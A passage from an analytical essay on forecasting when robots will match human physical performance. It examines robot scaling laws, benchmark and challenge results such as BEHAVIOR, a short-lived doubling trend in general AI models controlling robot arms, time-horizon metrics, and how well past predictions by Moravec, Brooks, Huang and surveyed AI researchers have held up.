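Automation also doesn't guarantee better research decisions. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that trains and tests robot policies without supervision. In the one case Yu measured, the system did not pick better versions of a policy than a person did. Together, these experiments show that AI can shorten the work on a single, well-defined task, but nobody has yet shown that it has made robotics as a whole progress faster.

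### Robot scaling laws

A forecaster might hope to use a scaling law to extrapolate over data or computing power instead of time. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presents such a law, based on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. A model's error in predicting the robot's next movement fell predictably as the amount of training data grew. *RoboJEPA* (2026) presents a similar law for computing power, using models that predict the results of a robot's actions. It fits four types of curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then chooses the one that best predicts the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. This is better than judging a curve by how well it fits old data, but the larger models aren't an independent test of the chosen curve because they were used to choose it.

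Both laws predict errors, and a small error can still mean a dropped glass. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured success directly by training a simulated arm on different numbers of demonstrations. They found that

log(1 − S) = a · log N + b

where S is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b depend on the task. When the arm had to put a peg into a hole with 10 millimetres of clearance, a was −0.72, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres, a was −0.19, and halving it took about 38 times as many.

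For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations needed followed a second law:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the clearance, c is the limit of the system's precision, and m and n are constants. N grows without bound as P approaches c, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg. This limit depended on the whole system, and Xu and colleagues could lower it by adding a camera at the robot's wrist or by using better demonstrations. Someone who only extended the curve would miss these improvements and conclude that no amount of data could get the robot past the limit.

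This supports the essay's warning that scaling laws for current methods might underestimate progress, since a law that is accurate for one system can be of very little use for predicting the next. Existing laws also leave out a lot about current systems. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot recordings are so repetitive that much of the data adds little, and that the usual measure of training compute excludes robot and operator time. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that these laws don't describe a robot that keeps acquiring skills after deployment, as Wang and colleagues' agents are meant to do.

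### Trials take time and robots have to be built

Physical trials limit both routes. Astra and Fable 5.1 took a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt when they controlled Wang and colleagues' robot live. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 attempts to see ten failures. One robot working day and night at that speed would need about two years and five months to make them. A hundred robots would need about nine days, so a company with enough money can avoid much of this delay by buying more robots.

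Adding robots helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Xiao and colleagues used eight robots instead of one and cut the time needed for the T-shaped block task from about five hours to two, a speedup of only 2.5 times. The agents also used disproportionately more computing, and each robot spent more of its time idle while the agents read one another's results. Hardware causes delays too, as when Wang and colleagues' grippers wore through their pads during practice.

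Forethought expects progress in the physical world to lag behind progress in AI for similar reasons. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but that robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model almost immediately, whereas a new factory takes one to two years to build. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Once AI can operate robots as well as people operate their bodies, Forethought thinks that number could double in about a year at first, and eventually in days or weeks.

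These delays matter less for robots that already exist. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, notes that a general model could control any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors or motors. A better model could therefore improve many robots at once. It would not add touch sensors or keep motors from overheating, so forecasts should allow for control to improve faster than hardware.

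### Trends can break upwards too

So far, general models have changed the best robots' methods more than their performance. Astra raised the top score on RoboDojo by only three percentage points. The case for faster progress depends mainly on how quickly these models are improving. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the models' scores on real robot arms doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026.

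A record of the best robots doesn't show such a change until the new method catches up. Someone who followed only the top of the RoboDojo ranking could have ignored GPT-5.5, which had a success rate of 0.9%. Data on the leading method also don't reveal a hidden ceiling, so a steady past trend is weak evidence against either a sudden acceleration or a slowdown. Forecasters can partly address this by also measuring methods that are still behind.

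Suppose robots need 12 more doublings on some measure to match human physical performance, and they manage one a year. Starting from the end of 2026, they would match humans at the end of 2038, so a forecast of 2035 would be wrong even if progress never slowed. But if general models halve the doubling time from the end of 2029, the remaining nine doublings take four and a half years, and robots match humans in mid-2034.

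A forecast can also come true after current methods stall if a new method makes up for the lost progress. Suppose there is a 40% chance that specialised models slow down too early for a forecast to come true, and a 30% chance that general models would make up for it in time. If these chances are independent, the forecast has a 28% chance of failing, rather than 40%. A critic who considers only whether current methods will stall will therefore overestimate the chance of failure.

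But the chances are probably not independent, because some obstacles would stop both kinds of model. Laurente-Ticong reports that when nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid in November 2026, the best could play a toy piano, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. They had particular trouble grasping things, which is also what roboticists find hardest to teach specialised models.

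## What measurements say about how good robots are and how fast they improve

To extend a trend in robot capability, a forecaster needs to know how well robots do some task today and how quickly they are improving. Researchers have measured robots' performance many times but have rarely measured how fast it improves, and most of those rare measurements cover a year or less.

### How good robots are

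In February 2026 Rivière and Denain published an audit of autonomous robots for Epoch AI. They picked 14 tasks, looked for the best robot at each one whatever its shape, and sorted the tasks into five categories:

| Category | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
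| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects in industry or the home, and only warehouse picking got a rating above "validated in lab". Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes anything from books to bags of Skittles out of storage at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. In May a reporter for Understanding AI watched a slower robot in a Chinese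 pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box, although the robot's maker, Galbot, said newer installations were twice as fast.

Robots' performance depends heavily on the exact task, as folding shows. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Physical Intelligence's robots can fold ordinary clothes, but they succeed 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and they take at least ten times as long as a person to fold a pair of jeans. At the other end of the table, the best furniture robot held planks of a single type in position while a person did all the screwing. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

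Rivière and Denain wrote a separate standard for each task, so the categories are harder to compare than they look. A laundry robot can take up to ten times as long as a person and still pass, while a furniture robot can take only four times as long and must assemble a furniture model that was not in its training. Physical Intelligence's and Figure's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold simple items, so they would have failed under the furniture time limit. The lenient laundry limit makes sense for a household, because people can leave a robot folding while they are out. But speed is part of human physical performance, and robots in the audit were typically three to ten times slower than people.

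Physical Intelligence completed ten of Holson's fifteen household challenges within three and a half months. Scientific American counted eleven, presumably including an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. The company did not count it because the rules didn't allow tools. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), its robots got 72% of the way through the tasks on average and finished about half of their attempts. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

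Some of the tasks were also slightly different from Holson's. In his key task, published by IEEE Spectrum, the robot receives a ring with at least two keys and a keychain. Physical Intelligence's robot picked up its key from a table, which may be easier or harder. The result is still impressive, because the robot had no force sensors and the company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The company also trained a general vision-and-language model on the same tasks without any earlier robot training, and it failed all of them.

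Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. In January 2026 he published a harder set of tasks, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By September, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. This is weaker evidence than a failed test, since companies announce successes and may not have tried the tasks.

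Benchmark results differ even more than the results of these challenges. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 12% on household tasks. The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation, but the report describes the household tasks as real and uses the difference in success rates to contrast predictable laboratories with unpredictable homes. An independent team, Robot Learning Collective, won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge by fully completing 12.4% of its attempts at 50 household tasks.

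The two figures therefore show that some simulated tasks are much harder than others, not how much harder real homes are than simulated ones. In BEHAVIOR, a two-armed robot on wheels has to move around a house and meet all of a task's goals. Human operators controlling the same simulated robot needed 6.6 minutes per task on average.

### Whether robots have already matched people

Robots have run faster than the best humans over 100 metres and the half-marathon. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, breaking a day-old record of 8.86, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record, set in 2009, is 9.58 seconds. The best time at the 2025 Games was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). The robot that won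 Beijing's half-marathon in April beat the human record of 57:20 by almost seven minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

Several of the robot sprinters, including the champion, then crashed into a padded barrier. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balance and impacts get much harder to control at speed. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), he added that the robot's fall raises more important questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

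The forecast that robots will match people by 2035 means different things depending on the task, and forecasters could cite good measurements whichever task they mean. Robots already match people at sprinting and come close at picking items in a warehouse built around the robot. To match people at folding jeans, they still have to become at least ten times faster and much more reliable. Nobody has shown a robot cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen.

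Even "cooking" is too broad a category for describing what a robot can do. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports one system's results on the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks. The system cooked a simulated brisket in seven of ten attempts and brussels sprouts in none. A person who can cook one can nearly always cook the other, so people tend to assume the same of robots, apparently wrongly.

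Averaging over many tasks keeps a forecaster from picking one favourable task, but the result still depends on which tasks are included. If half of a test were running events and half were household chores, robots could get half the maximum score without doing any chores. A forecaster interested in physical work in general needs a set of tasks that resembles that work, most of which involves handling objects.

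### One year of progress at household tasks

The 12.4% success rate on BEHAVIOR is already out of date. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) kept the original 50 tasks, added 50 more, and cut the time limit from twice the human operators' average time to one and a half times. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up still completed 41.2% of its attempts. The system that cooked the brisket completed 41.4% on the original 50 tasks, so the new tasks don't explain the rise.

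This is probably the best available comparison of robot manipulation from one year to the next. Most of the improvement seems to have come from new methods. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the 2025 winners kept their model and mainly trained it for longer. BEHAVIOR also gives a partial-credit score, which is the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved, with 1 for a complete success. On the original 50 tasks, the winners' model improved from 0.260 to 0.371. The team came ninth, while He and colleagues, who had switched to a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, scored 0.615 on all 100 tasks.

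The 2025 winners also let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, where it scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own model. The gap exaggerates Astra's advantage, because the winners chose those tasks after seeing Astra do better on them in trials. Still, it suggests that an average score can hide large differences between methods on particular tasks.

With only two editions of the challenge, nobody can tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A forecaster could still assume that next year will bring the same improvement as last year, but "the same improvement" has several meanings. The success rate rose by 29 percentage points, which means that it multiplied by 3.3. The failure rate fell from 87.6% to 58.8%, or by a third. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, went from 0.14 to 0.70, which is a factor of about five. Treating the two results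 as one year apart and repeating each of these changes gives very different forecasts:

| What repeats every year | Success rate after one more year | Time until 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate multiplies by 3.3 | 137%, which is impossible | 9 months |
| Success rate rises by 29 points | 70% | 2 years |
| Odds of success multiply by 5 | 78% | 3 years |
| Failure rate falls by a third | 61% | 10 years |

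All four rows fit the two results perfectly. The first uses a doubling time (here, about seven months), the most common way of stating progress in AI, but it is obviously wrong within a year. The second fails a year later, when another 29 points would take the rate to 99%, and the year after that beyond 100%.

Choosing between the last two rows takes some knowledge of how robots fail. Rare failures are harder to study than common ones, which is a reason to take the slower row more seriously as success rates get high. In that row, the failure rate falls by a third every year, so it takes just under six years to fall tenfold, which is still faster than Brooks's rule of ten years for each additional nine. But Brooks was writing about robots that customers use, while the dish task is simulated, so its gripper doesn't wear out.

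The comparison with people is also indirect. BEHAVIOR's time limit comes from human operators who steered a simulated robot by remote control, and a person using their own hands would presumably be much quicker. A 99% success rate would show that software can control this robot about as well as those operators could, given up to 50% more time, but not that the robot matches a person.

### The 54-day doubling time

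In results published in October 2026, Leet and colleagues measured the fastest rate of improvement. They gave nine general AI models control of a real robot with two arms. Some models ran with several settings, such as more reasoning or faster service, making 15 configurations in total. Each configuration made 20 attempts at each of six tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, putting the cap on a pen, packing and pouring toy fruit, and standing bottles upright.

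An attempt ended when the model stopped it, when the hardware failed or after 40 actions. The score depended on how far the model had got. In the safe task, for example, each of the three objects was worth 25%, and so was closing the lid afterwards. Leet and colleagues averaged the scores over all 120 attempts. For the configurations that had set a record when their models came out, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the release date. In this fit, scores doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days).

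The best models scored between 45% and 48%, mostly for partial progress, because they rarely finished a task. The best configurations of the nine models made 180 attempts at the bottle task in total. The robot stood one bottle upright in six of those attempts and never stood up two. However, the five stronger models each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while the four weaker models did so in at most 25%.

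Much of the difference came from grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. The stronger models were also better at checking whether they were holding a bowl, which they did by trying to lift it. The trend therefore reflects a real improvement in manipulation rather than an accident of scoring.

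The trend is based on models released between July and October 2026, a period of under four months that contains only about two doublings of 54 days. The fit also depends on a few record-setting results. Gemini 4 Argon had the top score of 48.4%, only 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. When Leet and colleagues resampled their data, Argon kept its record in 45% of the samples, which gave doubling times of around 53 days. In the other 55%, the doubling time was around 42 days. Leaving out any single record-setting model gave doubling times from 44.3 to 61.1 days.

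GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models tested, graded every attempt from camera footage. It did not come first, so any bias towards its own attempts was too small to make it win, but if it misjudged some kinds of movement, the scores of models that use them could be too high or too low. A sample of human grades would have settled this. Each attempt also kept its highest score even if the robot later knocked the objects over, so the scores can overstate how much of the task was complete at the end.

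The scores also depend on the limit of 40 actions. The models usually made steady progress until they finished, ran out of actions or did something they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. With a limit of 80 actions, nearly every model would have scored higher, so the score partly measures efficiency. Leet and colleagues defend this by arguing that a robot that takes twenty minutes over a small task has little practical value.

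The test also excludes the specialised models that control most robots today. It measures how quickly one new method is catching up, and a method that starts near zero can double its score easily, since an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as one doubling, the same as an improvement from 40% to 80%.

### A score that has to stop rising

If we extend the fitted trend from 48%, the score reaches 100% after

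53.9 × log₂(100/48) ≈ 57 days

The ends of the confidence interval give 38 or 63 days. The doubling must stop once a robot completes every task in every attempt, because the score cannot exceed 100%, and another 54 days on the same trend would give 200%.

Progress on this measure is therefore certain to slow soon, because of how the researchers defined the score. A critic who bet on that slowdown would win whether robots stopped improving in November 2026 or became better than any human in December.

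In practice it should come even earlier, because the bottle task may be nearly impossible with this set-up. The bottles stood far from the robot's base, and the models could tilt the gripper only slightly. If the score on that task stayed at zero, the average over the six tasks could not exceed 83%, which the trend reaches in about 43 days.

This problem affects every benchmark that reports a percentage. As robots approach 90% on RLBench, the curve has to flatten, and the curve alone can't distinguish this from a real stall in the technology. Researchers usually respond by building a harder benchmark, but then the record starts again, and nobody knows how a year of progress on the old test compares with a year on the new one.

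To forecast nine years ahead, we need a measure without such a ceiling. One possibility is the failure rate, which can keep halving, although testers need a very large number of attempts to measure it once failures become rare. Another is a tournament rating. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot-control models and the results give each model a rating like a chess player's. These ratings can rise indefinitely, but they only compare models with each other, so a forecaster can't use them to tell when robots will match people unless somebody enters a human operator in the tournament.

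Speed is easier to compare with human performance. Leet and colleagues also counted how many steps of a task each model completed per hour. The record rose from 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 54.4 for GPT-6 Astra, released 57 days later, and the fitted doubling time was 45.4 days. They did not time any people, but if a person could put three objects in a safe and close the lid in 20 seconds, that would be 720 steps an hour. On the fitted trend, the models would reach that rate in about five and a half months.

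That forecast is not very credible. Leet and colleagues call the trend exploratory because it has only four points. More importantly, Astra set the record using a faster and more expensive service from OpenAI, at $4.51 per step. With the same amount of reasoning on the ordinary service, it completed 31.5 steps an hour at $1.67 each. A large part of the recorded improvement therefore came from paying for quicker answers, and a company can only make that switch once. The most accurate model, Gemini 4 Argon, was also the slowest at 7.1 steps an hour, and sometimes left the arms in awkward positions for so long that one overheated. Matching human physical performance requires a single system that is both accurate and fast, and we can't predict when one will exist from records set by different systems.

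### Measuring robots by the length of the task

METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete, and it has no ceiling because someone can always devise a longer task. Hobbs and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how well AI could control a simulated robot arm in 2030.

METR tested the method outside software and found broadly similar doubling rates across nine benchmark domains, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that task length means the same thing in every domain. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR also found that for tasks about understanding videos, the time a person needs was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. Robots that work from camera images have to understand something very like video.

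A weak relationship makes the doubling time misleading, and the standard formula shows why. Let p be the chance that a system succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. METR's approach assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where α is the system's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If ability rises by δ every year, the horizon doubles δ/β times a year.

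Suppose δ is 0.4, which raises the success rate on any given task by at most ten percentage points in a year. If β is also 0.4, the horizon doubles once a year. If β is only 0.05, because length hardly affects success, the horizon doubles eight times a year. The robots improve by the same amount in both cases. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which measured AI on a wide range of tasks from the labour market, gives this as a reason to measure progress by the change in success rates instead of the horizon. It found that failure rates halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

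The 2025 BEHAVIOR results suggest that β might be small for robots. Robot Learning Collective found that task duration "does not appear to be a fundamental obstacle". Longer tasks were harder to finish completely because they had more steps, but the robot still made good partial progress on them. The tasks at which it never succeeded usually contained one awkward step, often one that needed such precision that human operators frequently failed at it too. Similarly, outside the simulation, threading a needle takes a person a few seconds and pushing a trolley across a warehouse takes several minutes, but the trolley is much easier for a robot.

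Nguyen and Fithian conclude that for robotics "the best task annotation may not be human time". Their method would also work with other properties of a task. Researchers would estimate each task's difficulty from which robots succeed at it, then check whether the property predicts that difficulty and whether it does so evenly across the whole range. One candidate is the clearance between two parts, since Xu and colleagues found that robots need far more demonstrations as it shrinks. But a horizon in millimetres would be harder to explain than one in hours, and it would leave out tasks such as making a bed, which is difficult for other reasons.

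Length probably does matter for longer jobs. Holson's second set of challenges includes two "long-horizon" tasks, but neither takes a person more than five minutes. Understanding AI contrasts such tasks with rebuilding an engine, which takes hours and requires a worker to keep track of what they have done. Physical Intelligence's newest model has a memory of up to 15 minutes. Robots may therefore have a problem with long tasks that doesn't show up in present tests, which last a few minutes. An estimate of when robots will manage two-day tasks extends the trend into a range with almost no data.

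Time horizons also leave out how long the AI takes. This omission is minor for software, where models usually work quickly, but serious for robots. An arm that takes 37 minutes to do a five-minute assembly job would count as having completed a five-minute task. Using task length to forecast human-level physical performance would require adding a time limit to the tasks, as BEHAVIOR does.

### Whether any trend is good enough to extend

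Public rankings of robot-control models might have supplied the missing record. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compared three of them and found that no model led all three. Newer models had reached the top of one ranking, but Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, was still second on another. Its high position would be very surprising if all robot models were doubling their abilities every two months. Specialised models may be improving slowly, or the pick-and-place tasks that dominate two of the rankings may no longer separate good models from very good ones.

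Testing robots also requires buying hardware and putting every object back after every attempt, which helps to explain why long records don't exist. When Meta ran a competition for robots that fetch household objects, about 60 teams entered the simulated part, and the organisers briefly tested three teams' entries on a real robot. Scores are also hard to standardise, according to Stanford HAI, because laboratories use different machines in different surroundings and can solve the same task in several acceptable ways.

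At the end of 2026, no trend in robot capability is long, stable and relevant enough to support a forecast for 2035 by itself. The records that go back decades track the number of robots or their cost, not what they can do. Sprint times improved enormously, but the comparison is between only two annual events, and sprinting has little to do with most physical work. Leet and colleagues measured the right kind of ability, but for less than four months and on a scale whose maximum robots will soon reach. Even without that limit, Gott's formula gives such a young trend very little chance of lasting until 2035. Epoch's audit covers the most relevant tasks, but only at a single moment, so it can't show how fast robots are improving.

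BEHAVIOR comes closest because its tasks resemble housework, the organisers kept the old tasks when they added new ones, and the improvement was large under stricter rules. It is reasonable to expect another clear improvement in 2027, around 60% to 80% if the challenge keeps its present form. Forecasts beyond 2027 depend mostly on which row of the table one believes. Three or four more editions with the same 50 tasks, or a repeat of Epoch's audit with unchanged standards, would narrow the choice considerably.

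Robots improved on nearly every measure that anyone has repeated, so the lack of a good trend is not evidence that progress will slow down. But a forecaster who cites a trend to predict that robots will match people by 2035 has to name it, and none of the available trends supports that date without much further judgement about which tasks matter, which scale to extend and how much of a simulated result will hold in a real kitchen.

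## How far expert judgement about robots can be trusted

Roboticists are well placed to make the judgements that a forecast for 2035 needs, because they know which parts break and how much help a robot had during a demonstration. But knowing what is wrong with today's robots may not help them predict when somebody will fix it. Several experts predicted dates long enough ago that we can now check them.

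### Moravec's robot lizard

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Hans Moravec, the roboticist known for Moravec's paradox, predicted that by 2010 mobile robots as big as people, with roughly the cognitive abilities of a lizard, would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He predicted that by 2040 machines would move around freely and have the intellectual abilities of a human being. The article treats the personal computers of 2008 as current, so the first deadline was only two years away.

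Moravec based these dates on computing power. The retina checks about a million small regions of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. He knew from building robot vision systems that each check takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so he multiplied to get 75 million MIPS and rounded up to 100 million. A robot lizard needed only 20,000 MIPS. A home computer managed about 10,000, and he expected computers to reach 100 million in 20 or 30 years.

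Moravec predicted the growth of computing power well, but the robots he expected did not follow. He mentions high-end desktops that already reached 50,000 MIPS, more than twice what he estimated a lizard-level robot would need, yet even in Rivière and Denain's 2026 audit no robot could reliably take out the rubbish. He had no good evidence of how much ability a robot would gain from a given amount of computing power. His estimate for a lizard may have been too low, or the software may have been the harder part. Either way, his date for human-level robots relies on the same assumed link between computing power and ability, so it deserves little weight.

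Moravec was more accurate about a simpler machine, a robot vacuum cleaner that would map its surroundings, follow a schedule and remember where to recharge. People can now buy one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes the reliability of such appliances to their fixed task. Moravec expected them to lead to cleaning robots with arms and then to general-purpose robots, but that step has taken longer than he thought.

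### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In mid-2026, he graded the last of the predictions with dates before 2030 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Nineteen remain open, including five about things he doesn't expect before 2050.

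Two of the newly graded predictions were about robots. Brooks had said nobody would deploy either of two kinds of robot before 2028: one that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, and one that carries a package from a van into a house. He marked both predictions as correct about 18 months early because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. He is very likely right about both.

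A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if the robot arrives late or never arrives. Brooks gave eight dates for four physical abilities: using dexterous hands, getting around a cluttered home, helping elderly people and delivering packages to the door. Seven of the eight are "no earlier than" dates. The exception is that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040, to which he added "(I hope!)". Anyone who doubted every product announcement would do well on a list like this. His record is therefore good evidence that he can recognise hype, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when a robot will arrive.

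Brooks's grading of his own predictions is also open to dispute. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Most people would say that Waymo already offers this. Brooks replies that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, whereas Waymo has remote staff who can give its cars instructions. The distinction is reasonable, but he added a category for such cases about seven years after making the predictions. In fairness, he now counts services like Waymo's when grading another prediction, that driverless taxis won't reach 50 large US cities before 2028, which makes that prediction easier to refute.

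Of Brooks's predictions about robots, the most likely to be wrong is probably that dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030. In January 2026 Erik Nieves, the head of Plus One Robotics, told Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) that the tiny motors needed for such hands didn't exist. By December The Economist was reporting that the best robot hands match or surpass human dexterity, though not human sensitivity. If companies start selling hands like these widely before 2030, Brooks will have been too pessimistic.

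Rodney Brooks gave 2026 as the earliest date for a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. In his update he says that nobody has demonstrated such a robot yet, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He has some authority here, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. However, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before. Figure ran the test itself, and counted every attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure.

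Brooks is right whether or not Figure's test counts as the demonstration, because it came in the first year he allowed, so we can't use this result to assess his judgement. The product dates will be a better test. 1X already sells a home humanoid called NEO, but a remote worker supervises the chores it can't do alone, and MIT Technology Review found that it needs an operator for most tasks. Brooks says his 2030 and 2035 dates are "in real danger" because there has been no demonstration. This is odd, as a late product would confirm them. He seems to have thought of them partly as estimates of when the robots would come, and those estimates could well be too early.

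### "This year"

Jensen Huang's forecast that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability in 2026 had the shortest deadline. *Jensen Huang is calling it* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes his answer but only paraphrases the question, so he may have meant something narrower. He was also speaking without notes, in a 90-minute press session that covered 25 topics, according to GamesBeat's *The AI and gaming world according to Jensen Huang* (2026).

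Jacobs also quotes Huang as saying that fine motor skills are extremely hard, that building a hand is hard, and that a robot "only has eyes, so it needs to have touch." A robot without touch or good hands can't match people at most physical work, so it is hard to see how he could have believed the short answer, taken literally. Huang had been more cautious in 2025, when he told reporters that humanoids were a few years away rather than five and would probably go to factories first, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). Less than a year later, he had shortened his forecast to one year.

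Huang's forecast has almost certainly failed. The usual argument for humanoids is that they could use tools and buildings designed for people. In November 2026 the roboticist Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that this argument presupposes functioning humanoid robots, and that "as of today, that is absolutely not the case." Huang's view of the order in which robots would gain abilities has held up better. He expected them to master moving around first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last. Humanoids outran the best human runners within months, while dexterity is still a problem.

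### What AI researchers expected

Moravec, Brooks and Huang are three people whom journalists chose to quote or who chose to publish, so they may not be typical. Surveys avoid some of this problem. In May and June 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, three of which required a robot body. Around 30 people answered each of these three. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and calculated the date by which each milestone had a 50% chance:

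| Milestone | 50% chance by | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as quickly as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not met |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Probably not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | Spring 2028 | Practically met in April 2026 |

The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged a pace that covers 5 km in just under 12 minutes. The best human times for 5 km are a little over 12.5 minutes, and the robot kept its pace for more than four times that distance. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that the robot navigated by itself. A remote-controlled robot finished even faster. However, teams could pick up robots that fell, and the winner needed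 help after a collision near the finish, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026).

A year earlier, anyone grading the researchers would have called their forecast of 2028 much too optimistic, although it concerned the one physical milestone that robots went on to reach early. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026) reports that only six teams finished the 2025 race, all in more than two and a half hours, and that operators guided the robots throughout.

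The laundry forecast is the most clearly wrong, because robots still fold laundry much more slowly than a person. Several well-funded companies have spent years on folding clothes, so lack of effort is not a convincing defence of the forecast. That defence relies on a later survey, in which "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Rivière and Denain found robots that could do only parts of furniture assembly, so a robot that can build any LEGO set is unlikely to exist.

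Even good forecasters would sometimes miss like this, because two independent events with a 50% chance each will both fail to happen a quarter of the time. The researchers also erred in the other direction, giving early 2026 for high-school essays that would earn good marks, which language models could write by 2023. The order of the physical milestones is more worrying, because the researchers expected running to come last and it came first. People who seriously misjudge which robot skill is harder will probably misjudge the dates too.

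Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up to the 2016 survey, lists some of the individual 2016 forecasts. Of the two researchers it includes for laundry, one gave a 10% chance within ten years and the other 50%. Expertise in robotics seems to have made little difference to forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything. Grace and colleagues compare their result with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts. In their own survey, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to reach this point in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

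*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, about 15% of those contacted. The date given for laundry in 2016 had already passed, and respondents still expected it to become feasible within another ten years. They expected a machine that could install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, or 2040. These answers are three years old and now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much forecasts depend on the way a survey asks its questions.

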